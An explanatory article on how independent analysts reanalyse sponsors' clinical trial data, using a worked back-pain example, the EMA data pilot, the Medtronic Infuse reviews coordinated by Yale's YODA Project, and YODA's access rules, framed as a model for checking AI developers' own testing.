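# Independent reanalysis of sponsors' clinical trial data, and what the same check would need in AI testing

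## What sponsors' trial data are and how a reanalysis works

A clinical trial is an experiment in which researchers give a treatment to one group of people and compare them with a similar group who get something else, often a placebo. The *sponsor* is the company or institution that runs or pays for the trial and holds its data. For most new drugs and medical devices, the sponsor is the company that hopes to sell the product. Universities and public bodies sponsor trials too, but the conflict of interest is clearest in commercial ones, where the sponsor's staff or contractors write the plan, collect the records, do the statistics and usually contribute to the article that doctors read.

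Independent reanalysis is one answer to that conflict. An *independent analyst*, someone who took no part in the original trial and does not work for its sponsor, is given the trial's data and checks whether the data support the sponsor's conclusion. The YODA Project at Yale University, founded in 2011, has helped outside researchers get access to trial data since 2013. Other platforms, such as ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com and Vivli, also take applications. This experience is relevant to AI because AI developers, like drug companies, run many of the tests by which others judge their products.

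"Data" here means *individual participant data*, the records of each trial participant rather than averages and totals. A reader can criticise published percentages without these records but needs them to recalculate the figures. *Overview and experience of the YODA Project with clinical trial data sharing* (Ross, Waldstreicher and colleagues, 2018) uses the US National Academy of Medicine's definition of data sharing, in which researchers outside the original team receive participant-level records and use them independently for scientific purposes.

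### From protocol to journal article

Suppose a company tests a new drug for chronic back pain by giving 100 patients the drug and 100 a placebo for twelve weeks. Such a trial would produce standard paperwork.

The trial starts with a *protocol*, which sets out who may enrol, what they get, how long the trial lasts and what counts as success. Here success is a "response", meaning a pain score that has fallen by at least half at week twelve. This protocol has no rule for a patient who quits in week three and so has no week-twelve score. The *statistical analysis plan* should fill that gap by setting out how the company will analyse the trial, ideally before anyone sees the results. Sponsors amend both documents as a trial goes on, often for good reasons. But a plan that the company rewrote after seeing the results deserves much less trust than one it signed beforehand, and an outsider who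 gets only an undated final version can't tell which kind it is.

At each patient visit, clinic staff enter what they find on a *case report form*. Anything the form has no box for stays in the clinic's own files. Suppose a woman leaves the trial in week three because the tablets make her faint when she stands up. Staff may record this as "dizziness" under adverse events and "patient's decision" under reason for leaving. Someone reading the form later won't know that the dizziness caused her to leave.

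Next, the sponsor's programmers turn the forms into datasets, generally in two layers. One holds the data roughly as the clinics entered them. The other is the analysis-ready dataset, which contains derived values for each patient, such as whether they count as a responder. Someone had to decide how to classify a patient who left in week three, and an analyst who receives only the analysis-ready layer can see that classification but not the evidence behind it.

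The *clinical study report* is the sponsor's full internal report of the trial, written for regulators and often hundreds of pages or longer. It includes tables for the planned analyses and accounts of individual serious harms, but most patients' data appear only in totals. Any remaining listings of individual patients may be in PDF form, so a reanalyst would have to extract the numbers before running a statistical program on them.

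The journal article comes last, with a few thousand words and a handful of tables. Readers of the imaginary one learn that 58.8% of patients responded on the drug against 42.1% on placebo, and that the drug was "well tolerated". A flow diagram might show how many patients left each arm, but the article leaves out why they left, which analyses the company planned and then dropped, and most of the less common harms. Ross and colleagues note that much of what clinical research produces is never published at all.

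An outside analyst therefore wants to go as far back up the chain as possible. In *Obtaining and managing data sets for individual participant data meta-analysis*, Ventresca, Schünemann and colleagues (2020) draw partly on their own experience of collecting records from trials of heparin in cancer patients. They advise researchers to consider asking for the protocol, the analysis plans, the analysis-ready dataset, the clinical study report and the annotated case report forms (forms with notes showing which box became which variable), as well as the participant data. The participant data alone are columns of codes, and without the plan the analyst cannot know what the sponsor had promised to do with them.

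### Reanalysis, reproduction and secondary analysis

A *reanalysis* uses a trial's existing data to answer the trial's original question again. A *reproduction* is a reanalysis that follows the original methods to check whether they give the published numbers. A *secondary analysis* uses the trial's data to answer a different question.

Reproduction is the narrowest check. It can catch programming mistakes, patients who are in the dataset but missing from the article, or a table that doesn't match the records. It can't catch a poor method because it repeats the same one. In the back-pain trial, a careful reproduction would return exactly 58.8% and 42.1%, and the company could truthfully announce that independent researchers had confirmed its numbers.

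To test the claim itself, the analyst has to change something about the method and see whether the conclusion still holds. But an analyst who already knows the published result can try different methods until one overturns it, just as a sponsor can try different methods until one gives a favorable result, and outsiders will find both equally hard to detect. Analysts should therefore write down their own plan before they open the data. If the article departed from the sponsor's original analysis plan, following that plan is better still, because the sponsor can hardly object to its own method.

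Most secondary analyses don't test the sponsor's claim. Ross and colleagues describe one application to YODA to study why patients with advanced genitourinary cancers failed the screening for trials, and another to study how representative trial populations are. Both studies are useful, and the second bears on which patients a result applies to, but neither would confirm or refute the finding that a drug worked in the people who took it. A large number of data requests therefore doesn't necessarily mean that many sponsors' claims are being checked.

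Researchers can also pool the participant records of several trials in an individual participant data meta-analysis. Ventresca and colleagues explain that this lets researchers verify earlier findings and apply one set of definitions to every trial, which helps when "response" was defined differently across the trials. If researchers use the pooled data to answer the trials' original question, the meta-analysis works as a reanalysis of all of them.

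A reanalysis takes the trial records as given. If a clinic invented patients, or staff guessed who was on placebo and scored them accordingly, the data may look normal. Odd statistical patterns sometimes reveal such problems, but confirming them generally requires an inspector to visit the clinic.

### The choices that can move a result

In 2014 Shanil Ebrahim and colleagues collected the published reanalyses of randomised trials. *The Value of Reanalysis of a Clinical Trial*, a post on the medical site Sensible Medicine, gives examples of what the reanalysts changed: the statistical method, the definition of an outcome, the handling of missing data, and whether to count patients by the group they were assigned to or the treatment they took. About a third of the reanalyses led to a different interpretation.

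In the back-pain trial, 50 of the 100 patients on the drug respond and 15 drop out. On placebo, 40 of the 100 respond and 5 drop out. The result depends on what the analyst does with the 20 people who dropped out.

| Treatment of the dropouts | Drug | Placebo | Gap (points) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 50 of 85 (58.8%) | 40 of 95 (42.1%) | 16.7 | about 0.025 |
| Count all as failures | 50 of 100 (50%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 10 | about 0.155 |
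| Extreme case against the drug: only placebo dropouts respond | 50 of 100 (50%) | 45 of 100 (45%) | 5 | about 0.48 |
| Extreme case for the drug: only drug dropouts respond | 65 of 100 (65%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 25 | about 0.0004 |

The p-value is the chance of a gap at least this large if the drug made no difference, and by convention a value below 0.05 counts as "statistically significant". Without the dropouts, 90 of the remaining 180 patients responded, or 50%, which gives the 16.7-point gap a standard error of about 7.5 points. The gap is then roughly 2.24 standard errors, for a p-value of about 0.025. With all patients included, the gap is 10 points and the standard error about 7.0, so the ratio is 1.42 and the p-value about 0.155. The trial therefore succeeds or fails depending on whether the company's analysis includes the dropouts.

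Leaving people out of the analysis is hard to defend here. Random assignment made the two groups alike at the start, apart from chance differences, which is why a difference at the end can be attributed to the drug. But three times as many people then left the drug arm as the other arm. If they left because the tablets made them faint or didn't relieve their pain, removing them leaves a drug group made up of people the drug suited. Trial statisticians therefore generally prefer to count everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to, which is called the *intention-to-treat* principle.

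That principle determines which patients to count, but not how to record a patient who has no week-twelve score. An analyst can count her as a failure, though that is harsh if she left because her back had stopped hurting. The analyst can also carry forward her last recorded score, or estimate the missing score from similar patients who stayed. All three are guesses. The two extreme cases in the table show that, with full follow-up, the gap in these 200 patients could have been anything from 5 to 25 points.

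The evidence changed less than the verdict, though. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects compatible with the data, runs from about 2 to 31 points when the dropouts are left out and from about −4 to 24 when they are counted as failures, so the two ranges mostly overlap. "The reanalysis overturned the trial" can be a fair description even when the result has shifted only modestly across the arbitrary threshold for statistical significance, so it's worth comparing the size of the effect under both methods before deciding how much the reanalysis matters.

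A sponsor can also change the reported result by switching the *primary outcome*, the measure it names in advance as the main test of the treatment. If a company records ten measures of pain for a drug that does nothing, and the measures are independent, the chance that at least one reaches p below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Real pain measures rise and fall together, so the chance would be lower, but still well above 5%. If the company then names that measure the primary outcome, it can publish an accurate number and still mislead readers, who would need the dated protocol to detect the switch.

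The harms an article reports depend on how they were coded. Clinic staff write down what patients report, and coders then assign each report to a term in a standard dictionary. Suppose eight of 100 patients on the drug felt faint or fainted, and the coders file three under dizziness, two under near-fainting, two under fainting and one under low blood pressure. If the article lists only harms that affected at least 5% of patients, it leaves out all eight cases, although together they amount to 8%. To regroup the reports properly, an analyst needs the original wording as well as the codes.

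Analysts can also adjust for differences between the arms at the start of the trial. Suppose that 45 of the drug patients but 55 of the placebo patients began with severe pain, an imbalance that could easily arise by chance. If dropouts count as failures, 14 of the 45 severe patients respond on the drug, against 13 of the 55 on placebo. Among the milder patients, 36 of 55 respond on the drug, against 27 of 45 on placebo. Comparing patients within each severity group reduces the average gap between drug and placebo from 10 percentage points to about 6.5. Such adjustment is respectable and often makes the estimate more precise, provided the analyst named the variables in advance. An analyst who can choose among a dozen variables after seeing the results has another way to get the answer he wants.

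### What regulators do with patient-level data

Regulators' statisticians are also independent analysts, and they can see the data before a product reaches the market. The US Food and Drug Administration receives patient-level data with companies' applications and runs its own analyses. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) has relied mainly on sponsors' reports. According to EMA's *Use of clinical study data in medicine evaluation*, companies send aggregated summaries, or individual patient data as PDF listings, which can hinder analysis and slow the evaluation. EMA's medicines committee can ask for the underlying electronic data but does not get them by default.

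In 2022 EMA launched a pilot in which companies volunteer those data with an application. EMA's *Proof-of-concept pilot on using data from clinical studies in medicines evaluation* covers the first five applications, up to December 2023. In its survey of participants, 83% saw added value for the assessment in at least one respect, such as insights that were not visible in the summaries or fewer questions to send back to the company, and 93% saw added value for choosing which trial sites to inspect. Participants thought statistical analysis was most worthwhile for complex applications and for products with a contentious balance of benefit and risk. These results are encouraging, but they are participants' opinions and don't measure how often the data changed a decision. The pilot also revealed a shortage of expertise in statistical programming and biostatistics across Europe's regulators.

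EMA and the national agencies have since extended the pilot, which remains open to applicants until further notice. They had selected thirteen applications by December 2025, and the group's co-chairs call the pilot successful in EMA's *Network Data Steering Group (NDSG)* (2026). Thirteen is a small number for more than three years, given that EMA assesses dozens of new medicines annually. Since participation is voluntary, a sponsor with something to hide would presumably not apply.

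A new EU medicines law could change this. The European Commission originally proposed that companies submit the data with every initial application, a plan the trade publication Pink Sheet covered under the headline *EMA Eyes 2028 For US-Style Routine Submission Of Clinical Trial Raw Data*. The Council of the European Union's negotiating draft of October 2024, *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), has a weaker rule. Companies would supply raw data when the authority requests them, which is close to the power EMA already has. The EU published the finished law in December 2026, to enter into force on the 23rd, according to RAPS's *EU's new pharmaceutical legislation to enter into force this month* (2026). It is due to apply from 2028, according to the timeline in EMA's *Reform of the EU pharmaceutical legislation*. If the final law kept the Council's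 wording, the amount of checking will depend on how often European regulators ask for data and whether they have hired enough statisticians to use them.

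## Medtronic's Infuse bone graft

The first product reviewed through the YODA Project was Infuse, a spinal fusion product made by the American device company Medtronic. Spinal fusion permanently joins vertebrae to relieve pain or correct a deformity, and it works only if new bone grows between them. Surgeons traditionally take a piece of bone from the rim of the patient's pelvis and place it between the vertebrae, but taking the bone can itself cause pain and complications. With Infuse, they instead insert a collagen sponge carrying rhBMP-2 (recombinant human bone morphogenetic protein-2), a protein that stimulates bone to form there.

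The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Infuse in 2002 for anterior lumbar interbody fusion, an operation in which the surgeon reaches the lower spine from the front. Surgeons soon used it elsewhere in the spine. According to *Conflict of Interest in Spine Research Reporting*, the share of US fusions using the type of protein in Infuse rose from 0.69% in 2002 to 24.89% in 2006. American doctors may use an approved product for unapproved purposes, called off-label use. A shareholder lawsuit listed in BONEZONE's *Looking back at Infuse 2002 to today* (2013) alleged that off-label use made up more than 85% of Infuse sales.

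### The accusations

The company-funded papers made the protein look remarkably safe. According to *Under-reported complications related to BMP use in spine surgery* (Aspenberg, 2011), investigators in 13 trials with 780 patients in total attributed no complications to it. FDA databases and studies without company funding contained reports of bone dissolving near the implant and of swelling that blocked patients' airways. In 2008, the FDA warned surgeons about life-threatening complications in neck operations, a use it had never approved.

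In June 2011 *The Spine Journal* published a critique by its editor, Eugene Carragee, and colleagues. They compared the company-funded papers with FDA documents and later studies, and put the risk of adverse events at 10 to 50 times what the papers had reported. In MPR News' *Senate committee report highly critical of Medtronic* (2012), Carragee called the absence of any complication "astounding", since even aspirin has some ill effects. Aspenberg, a Swedish orthopaedic researcher, wrote that several of the papers were almost certainly meant to deceive.

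The US Senate Finance Committee opened an inquiry that same month and obtained more than 5,000 documents from Medtronic. The committee reported in October 2012, in *Baucus-Grassley Investigation into Medtronic Reveals Manipulated Studies, Close Financial Ties with Researchers*, that Medtronic employees had edited, and in places written, papers published under physicians' names without disclosing their role. Medtronic had paid the physician authors about $210 million between 1996 and 2010 in royalties, consulting fees and other arrangements. In one email exchange, an employee advised against publishing the full list of adverse events in a 2005 article. Company officials also inserted passages stressing how painful the hip-bone alternative was. Medtronic "vigorously disagreed" that it had improperly influenced the papers or under-reported harms, according to KFF Health News' *Senate Investigation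 Culminates In Report Criticizing Medtronic*.

The critics said that the papers had left out harms, which anyone with the trial records could check by counting. They also suspected that Infuse hurt more patients than hip bone grafts did, and settling that required comparing the two groups in the trials. The records supported the claim about the papers much more clearly than the suspicion about Infuse.

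### Two teams, one set of data

In August 2011 Medtronic agreed to give Yale its participant-level data. It also provided $2.5 million, which the orthopaedic trade publication RYOrtho described as unconditional. Yale, rather than Medtronic, chose and paid the analysts. After an open call for proposals, it picked the Centre for Reviews and Dissemination at the University of York, in England, and a group at Oregon Health & Science University. Both specialise in systematic reviews, which gather and assess all the studies on a question.

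*Comparison of two independent systematic reviews of trials* (Low, Ross and colleagues, 2017) describes how Yale agreed on common research aims with the two teams, and how each team then wrote its own protocol. In early December 2011 Yale sent both teams the records of 17 trials with 2,091 participants, of whom 1,077 had received rhBMP-2 and 1,014 had not. Eight of the trials were small pilots, eight were the pivotal trials, and one was a trial that Medtronic had stopped for commercial reasons. The teams also got protocols, guides to the variables, internal reports, short case histories of adverse events, and 1,229 reports of harm that the FDA had received since 2003.

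The teams did not discuss their methods with each other and had to send any questions for Medtronic through a coordinator at Yale. In August 2012 each team submitted a draft to a separate review panel, and no reviewer saw both drafts. A Medtronic representative took part in the reviewing, so the company could comment before publication. *Annals of Internal Medicine* published both papers in June 2013. According to Medical Xpress' *Previous studies overstated evidence on Medtronic spinal fusion product, review finds* (2013), neither team learned the other's findings until the journal had accepted both manuscripts.

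These were good safeguards, though the project's account slightly overstates them. Low and colleagues, who include the project's leaders and members of both teams, write that neither the teams nor their funders had a financial interest in the product. That is true of Yale, which passed the money on, but the money came from Medtronic. The arrangement kept the sponsor from choosing its examiners or directing their work. But it depended on a sponsor willing to pay for the examination, and Medtronic agreed only after two months of very bad publicity.

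### What the teams found

*Safety and effectiveness of recombinant human bone morphogenetic protein-2 for spinal fusion* (Simmonds et al., 2013) reports the York results. York's main analysis used 11 of Medtronic's trials, with 1,302 patients, and one trial of 106 patients that Medtronic had not funded. The Oregon team, led by the biostatistician Rongwei Fu, knew of that trial but did not ask for its participant data. It also analysed each type of operation separately, whereas York combined them. Only two types had enough trials to pool: the approved anterior operation, and posterolateral fusion, in which surgeons place the graft along the back and sides of the spine.

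The table gives the main results, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. A ratio above 1 means the outcome was more common with rhBMP-2.

| Outcome | York | Oregon |
|---|---|---|
| Fusion at 24 months (ratio) | 1.12 (1.02 to 1.23) | Anterior: 1.05 (0.88 to 1.24); posterolateral: 1.16 (0.96 to 1.41) |
| Physical function, points out of 100 | 1.9 better (0.6 to 3.2) | Anterior: 3.7 better (0.9 to 6.5); posterolateral: 1.1 better (−0.6 to 2.9) |
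| Cancer by 24 months (ratio) | Not reported | 3.45 (1.98 to 6.00) |
| Cancer by 48 months (ratio) | 1.98 (0.86 to 4.54) | 1.82 (0.84 to 3.95) |

York concluded that rhBMP-2 increases fusion, and Oregon that it doesn't. Their numbers are much closer than that sounds. York's ratio lies between Oregon's two, but splitting the patients by operation leaves fewer in each group, so Oregon's intervals are wider and both include 1, meaning no difference. A rough combination of Oregon's two ratios, weighting each by its precision, gives about 1.10 with an interval of 0.97 to 1.25. The two estimates nearly coincide, and happen to fall on opposite sides of the threshold for statistical significance. (Low and colleagues' comparison gives York's increase as 12% in the text and as a ratio of 1.14 in the table, so even the published record of this exercise contains a loose number.)

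Both ways of grouping the patients are defensible. York found no sign that the results differed by type of operation, which is a fair reason to pool them, though a surgeon planning one particular operation might still prefer Oregon's version. It would help to know that each team chose its grouping before looking at the data, but the public registrations don't show this. They are dated 23 February 2012, about eleven weeks after Yale had sent the data, and they leave out the detailed methods of analysis. The full protocols, which the teams deposited with Yale, are a better record of what each had planned.

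The higher fusion rate York found also made little difference to patients. On a standard disability questionnaire, the rhBMP-2 group scored 3.5 percentage points better at two years, with an interval of 0.5 to 6.5. Earlier research had put the smallest improvement patients would notice at between 4 and 17 points. For physical function, York's average gain of 1.9 points and Oregon's best result, 3.7 after the anterior operation, were both below the corresponding threshold of 5.4. Only 69% of the patients given hip bone counted as fused after two years. York thought this was lower than surgeons would generally expect and suspected that Medtronic's definition of fusion, which York had used, was too strict.

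York found that the odds of pain at or shortly after surgery were 78% higher with rhBMP-2 (odds ratio 1.78, interval 1.06 to 2.95). This weakens the main argument for Infuse, which is that it spares patients a painful bone harvest from the hip. Patients knew which treatment they had received, which could have affected their answers, but one would expect people who had avoided the hip operation to report less pain.

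The cancer result is the hardest to interpret. Oregon found a high ratio of 3.45 at two years, but cancers were rare in both groups and of many different kinds, which makes a single cause less likely. By four years, Oregon's ratio had fallen to 1.82, close to York's 1.98, and neither team could rule out chance. Oregon's two-year interval is also surprisingly narrow. Cancers accumulate, so the four-year estimate should normally be more precise, but here it is less precise. The somewhat smaller number of patients in the four-year analysis (1,183 against 1,450) may partly explain this, as may Oregon's statistical model. The four-year figures seem the better guide because two teams using different methods agree on them. They are compatible with anything from a slightly lower risk of cancer to a risk four times as high.

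The Oregon review gave some biological reasons to take the cancer signal seriously. Animal studies don't suggest that rhBMP-2 causes cancer, but some tumours produce proteins from the same family and grow in response to them. Cancers that appear within two to four years would be more consistent with rhBMP-2 speeding up existing tumours than with it starting new ones.

The teams could assess other harms only as far as the clinics had recorded them. Oregon found clear increases in wound complications and in trouble with swallowing or speaking after neck surgery. It was also concerned about retrograde ejaculation, in which semen enters the bladder and which can cause infertility, and about bone growing where it shouldn't, but the trials had recorded these too sparsely for it to reach a conclusion. York had to rely on published nonrandomized studies for the same harms.

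Although they agreed on so much, the teams gave doctors different advice. The Oregon team wrote that it was hard to identify any clear reason to use rhBMP-2 in spinal fusion. The York team thought surgeons should explain the small benefits and possible harms to patients and let them choose. Christine Laine, the editor of *Annals*, thought the agreement between the two teams should temper enthusiasm for the product. Surgeons who read only one paper could have come away with a noticeably different impression from those who read only the other, which is a good reason to fund two reanalyses.

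### The harms left out of the papers

The York team then used the same records to check the published papers. Rodgers, Brown and colleagues (2013), in *Reporting of industry funded study outcome data*, compared the participant data, Medtronic's internal reports, and the 32 journal articles and conference abstracts they could find, which covered 11 of the 17 trials. For each randomised trial, they counted how many of the outcomes Medtronic had collected were published. They then ran the same meta-analysis of benefits on each of the three sources.

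Rodgers and colleagues found almost identical benefits for pain whether they pooled the published results or Medtronic's own data, even though the published reports of individual trials included between 56% and 88% of the effectiveness outcomes collected. The results for fusion were also similar across the two sources. For pain, then, pooling the published figures would have given the right answer without Medtronic's cooperation.

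The published papers were nearly useless for assessing harms. The published randomised trials had collected 2,302 adverse events, but the literature included only 533 (23%). Trials of Infuse itself, as opposed to other preparations of the protein, had collected 1,108, of which 122 (11%) were published. (The University of York's press release, *Adverse events under-reported* (2013), gives slightly lower figures of 18.5% and 10.5%.) Some articles listed only events that were "serious", "related" or "unanticipated" without defining those terms, so what readers saw depended on an investigator's unexplained judgement.

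Infuse did not necessarily cause the missing events, which include harms in the hip-bone groups. The Oregon team found that the papers had under-reported complications in patients with and without rhBMP-2. In its analysis, between 77% and 93% of spinal fusion patients had some adverse event within two years, whichever treatment they got.

RYOrtho confused two different comparisons when it used York's results to attack Carragee. It set his "10 to 50 times" beside York's odds ratio of 1.78 for early pain and accused him of something close to scientific malpractice. But Carragee was comparing actual harms with published ones, whereas the 1.78 compares Infuse patients with hip-bone patients. The closest test of his claim in the York data is the share of adverse events that were published, and the papers reported only about a ninth of those among Infuse patients. Carragee was right that the papers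 greatly underreported harms, although his upper figure of 50 looks too high as an overall estimate, even if it might hold for particular complications.

The part of the reanalysis most damaging to Medtronic therefore required hardly any statistics, only a count of the adverse events in the company's files and another of those in the papers. Rodgers and colleagues add that, because Medtronic's internal reports contained far more adverse events than the publications, access to the reports alone would have allowed a much better safety review. They still preferred the participant data, which allowed the most detailed analysis and took no more work than piecing together results from scattered articles.

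### Medtronic's reading, and what followed

In *First-of-Its-Kind Independent Review of INFUSE® Bone Graft Coordinated by Yale University* (2013), Medtronic said that the same reviews added to the evidence that Infuse was safe and effective in its approved uses. It pointed out that its original trials had aimed to show that Infuse worked as well as bone harvested from the hip, without the need for a harvest, and that both teams had found roughly equal results. It also said that it had reported all adverse events from its approval trials to the FDA, and that they appeared in the product's labelling.

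Medtronic had a point about effectiveness. A patient might reasonably choose a product that works no better than hip bone, because it avoids the harvest. An editorial published with the reviews, which RYOrtho quotes at length, came to a similar view for some patients. In the anterior operation, taking hip bone requires a second incision, and the editorial said that avoiding it might well be worth a very small increase in cancer risk. It saw less reason to accept any added risk in posterolateral fusion, where the surgeon can often reach suitable bone through the same incision. In the front of the neck, it advised against rhBMP-2 unless the surgeon had a compelling reason, such as repairing an earlier fusion that had failed.

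The company was less convincing on harms. Its label listed complications for the approved operation, but most Infuse patients apparently had a different one, so the list did little for them. Medtronic also said that the data did not support a causal link with cancer, citing the trials, laboratory work and other researchers' studies. The two reviews left that question open. Medtronic said it had funded a study of cancer in a large national insurance database and was planning a patient registry, which is a sensible response when trials are too small to settle the question.

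It is hard to show that the reviews changed what happened to Infuse, because so much had happened before they appeared. Quarterly sales had peaked at $221 million in early 2009, after the FDA's warning and well before the critique in *The Spine Journal*. Annual sales were still around $800 million in the fiscal year that ended in April 2012. By 2014 surgeons had largely stopped using the protein in the front of the neck, mostly in response to the earlier reports of swelling. Medtronic settled the shareholders' lawsuit for $85 million in March 2012, and according to BONEZONE the Justice Department closed its investigation two months later without finding wrongdoing. In 2013 Medtronic maintained that the label already covered the known risks, and the company was talking to the FDA about approving further uses.

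### The study that Yale did not get

In April 2016 the Minneapolis *Star Tribune* revealed that Medtronic had collected much more evidence about Infuse. Between 2006 and 2008 the company had run a chart review, in which researchers examined the medical records of patients who had already received the product. The review covered 3,647 patients at 26 sites, considerably more than all 17 trials together, and found 1,045 adverse events, according to Ortho Spine News' *Medtronic says failure to report Infuse data was unintentional* (2016). Medtronic stopped the study in 2008. Employees then filed the data away without reporting the events to the FDA, according to Fierce Biotech's *Medtronic shut down study of Infuse bone graft*. The company did not assess the events until 2013.

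Medtronic (2016) called the newspaper's insinuations false but acknowledged that it had not archived the study properly or fully assessed the information. In letters to two senators, it blamed unclear reporting policies and the lack of a master list of its clinical activities, and said it had no indication that anyone had deliberately withheld the events. It also said the records included four deaths, which the reporting doctors had not linked to Infuse. Star Tribune's *Lost Medtronic data showed serious risks with Infuse surgical implant* (2018) reported that the files contained evidence of potentially deadly problems after neck surgery.

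Medtronic's defence was that the Yale project's two reviews had covered only adverse events from clinical trials, according to Becker's Spine Review's *Medtronic responds to scathing Star Tribune investigative report*. A chart review isn't a clinical trial, so the company may well have met the exact terms of its agreement. But people involved had described that agreement more broadly. The University of York's *A bone to pick* (2013) referred to all of Medtronic's patient-level clinical research data, which a reader would naturally take to include a study of 3,647 patients.

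The chart review covered only patients who had received Infuse, so it couldn't have shown whether hip bone was safer. But it recorded what happened in ordinary practice, including neck surgery, where the trials had few patients and the worst complications had occurred. Neither team could have known that the files existed. Even an independent analyst who checks everything a sponsor hands over depends on the sponsor for a list of what exists, and a company without a master list may not be able to supply one even if it wants to.

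### Four requests

The second half of Medtronic's agreement with Yale was meant to allow further checks. From June 2013 any researcher could apply for the trial data, and approved applicants received the files by secure transfer and could analyse them on their own computers. YODA's later arrangement with Johnson & Johnson was stricter, because it kept the data on a remote platform.

Ross and colleagues count only four requests for the data, all of which YODA approved. Two of the projects were never completed because the researchers had too little time or too many other commitments. The other two led to papers in the journal *Spine* in 2016. One examined how patients' characteristics affected the estimates of benefit and harm, and two of its four authors, Fu and Roger Chou, had worked on the Oregon review. The other was about whether it matters to patients if an X-ray shows that their vertebrae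 haven't fused. Both were mainly secondary analyses, and only one came from a group that had not already worked with the data.

The lack of interest has several plausible explanations. Two expert teams had just published on the obvious questions, so a third reanalysis would have been hard to fund and to place in a good journal. The files were also laborious to use, because Medtronic's trials did not share a common format and applicants had to recode variables before they could combine the data. The commissioned teams had faced much the same files, but they had money, a deadline and two guaranteed papers.

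YODA received no requests after January 2014, and Medtronic withdrew the data in the summer of 2015. By the time the *Star Tribune* reported on the missing chart review in April 2016, researchers could no longer apply to re-examine the trials in light of it.

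## How YODA, ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com and Vivli grant access

For the Medtronic trials, Yale picked two teams and paid them. On the platforms that followed, researchers apply with their own questions. All three platforms described here use *managed access*, meaning that applicants get data only after someone has approved their research proposal. Yale makes that decision at YODA. At ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com (CSDR) and Vivli, the company that ran the trial can often still refuse, which is a drawback when the purpose is to check that company's work.

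### One request through YODA

After Medtronic, YODA's main partner was Johnson & Johnson, which began sharing its drug trials in October 2014 and later added trials of medical devices and some consumer products. Yale School of Public Health's *Yale University Open Data Access (YODA)*, a guide for researchers updated in January 2026, names only two current partners, Johnson & Johnson and its former consumer business, Kenvue. Together they have listed more than 500 trials.

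Suppose the imaginary back-pain trial is one of these, and a rheumatologist doubts the company's decision to leave out the 20 patients who quit. She starts with YODA's public list, which links to each trial's registration and publications and shows which documents come with the data. If the trial weren't listed, she could ask for it. According to Ross and colleagues, such inquiries took a median of 15 days to answer up to August 2018.

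She then writes a proposal setting out her question, her team and the data she needs. Everyone with a substantial role in the project declares conflicts of interest and takes a short course on the terms of use. Her employer must be an organisation that can oversee research and sign a contract for her, such as a university, hospital or government agency. This rules out a journalist, or a retired statistician working independently. She doesn't need a statistician on her team, though some early users gave up because they lacked the skills for the analysis.

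Several clinical researchers at YODA read each proposal without knowing who wrote it or who is paying for it. This protects known critics of a company, whose names might otherwise count against them. The reviewers ask whether the purpose is clear, whether the work would add to general medical knowledge, and whether the requested data could answer the question. Confirming earlier research counts as a valid purpose, so YODA can't turn an applicant away merely because the company has already published an answer. If the reviewers can't judge a proposal's merit, they consult outside experts who have no ties to Yale or the company.

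The company also gets the proposal, without the researcher's name. It checks whether the data are ready to share, whether they include the variables the researcher needs, and whether anyone is already doing a similar analysis. In the genitourinary cancer project mentioned earlier, the company warned that the trials had not always recorded why patients failed screening, but the researcher went ahead. An overlapping study doesn't block a request either. But the company learns what an outsider plans to test perhaps a year or more before any paper appears, which gives it plenty of time to prepare its reply.

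YODA aims to decide on a request within 30 days and to supply the data within 30 days of receiving the signed contract. It takes longer if the company has not yet removed identifying details from the trial data. When one researcher asked for all 123 trials then on the list, YODA estimated that preparing them would take at least six months, and the researcher settled for the ones that were ready.

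YODA posts approved proposals in full, along with its own reviews and the company's assessment. YODA co-director Joseph Ross says in Clinical Leader's *A Decade Of Data Sharing* (2025) that asking for plans in advance lets peer reviewers check whether researchers stuck to them. This gives limited protection against a reanalyst who goes looking for a contrary result, since YODA doesn't examine the statistics in detail and a vague plan might well pass.

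The contract is a *data use agreement* between Yale and the rheumatologist's university. Lawyers can spend a long time on such agreements, so YODA has three standard versions, for American institutions, US government researchers and foreign institutions, according to the National Academy of Medicine's *Sharing Health Data* (2022). The researcher promises not to try to identify patients, pass the data on, or use them for any purpose other than the one in her proposal. Reanalysts often find problems they weren't looking for. If she finds nothing wrong with the handling of dropouts but notices that the harms look odd, she would presumably have to go back to YODA before investigating them.

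She now has a year, which she can extend one year at a time. She works in a *secure research environment*, a remote computer system where she can analyze the data with programs such as R and Stata but can't download the data. Early users complained to YODA that the system was hard to learn and sometimes shut down, losing their work. It also had room for only a limited number of users. YODA has since changed platforms and, according to Ross, can now accommodate everyone.

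When the year or the project ends, the researcher must report her results to YODA for public posting, even if no journal publishes them. Ross says that many early applicants treated the data as an "extra" project and never finished, so YODA made this requirement more explicit and began reviewing every project annually. For five years afterwards, she can return to the data to answer questions about her paper, but she must submit a new application for any new analysis.

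### What YODA's rules mean for checking a sponsor

YODA insists on the final say over every request. Clinical Research News' *Johnson & Johnson Invests More Data In YODA Project* (2017) quotes Ross's summary of Johnson & Johnson's position: "if you want to use our data, go ask Yale." The company can point out practical problems with a proposal for a listed trial, but it can't reject the proposal because it dislikes the question.

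It has more influence over what is on the list. For a trial that isn't ready to share, the company assesses whether it can legally release the data and whether the work of preparing them is manageable. If it developed the drug with another firm, that firm must agree too. Johnson & Johnson and its fellow sponsors also pay YODA's entire costs, and Medtronic's withdrawal in 2015 shows that a company can leave. Yale is independent in its decisions, then, but it needs companies that are willing to keep paying for them. (Ross and colleagues, whose article is the fullest account of these rules, include employees of both Johnson & Johnson and Medtronic.)

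Under the data use agreement, nobody may use the data for litigation or commercial purposes. Before YODA opened its data to all researchers, it consulted regulators, companies, researchers and patients. According to the National Academy of Medicine, some worried about lawsuits and about "data dredging", or searching a dataset until something turns up. Without such a rule, a company might understandably refuse to share. But people preparing a lawsuit are among the few with both the money and the motive to go through a sponsor's records line by line, and the rule keeps them out. It presumably doesn't stop a lawyer from citing someone else's published reanalysis.

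Researchers must also tell the company about any notable safety finding, because American manufacturers have a legal duty to report such findings to regulators. The company therefore hears about the problem first. Researchers are supposed to publish in a journal or present at a scientific meeting before taking their results to newspapers or the internet. This protects the company and the public from careless analyses, but it delays careful ones by months. YODA gets a copy of any paper before publication and, according to the National Academy of Medicine, the company gets the abstract.

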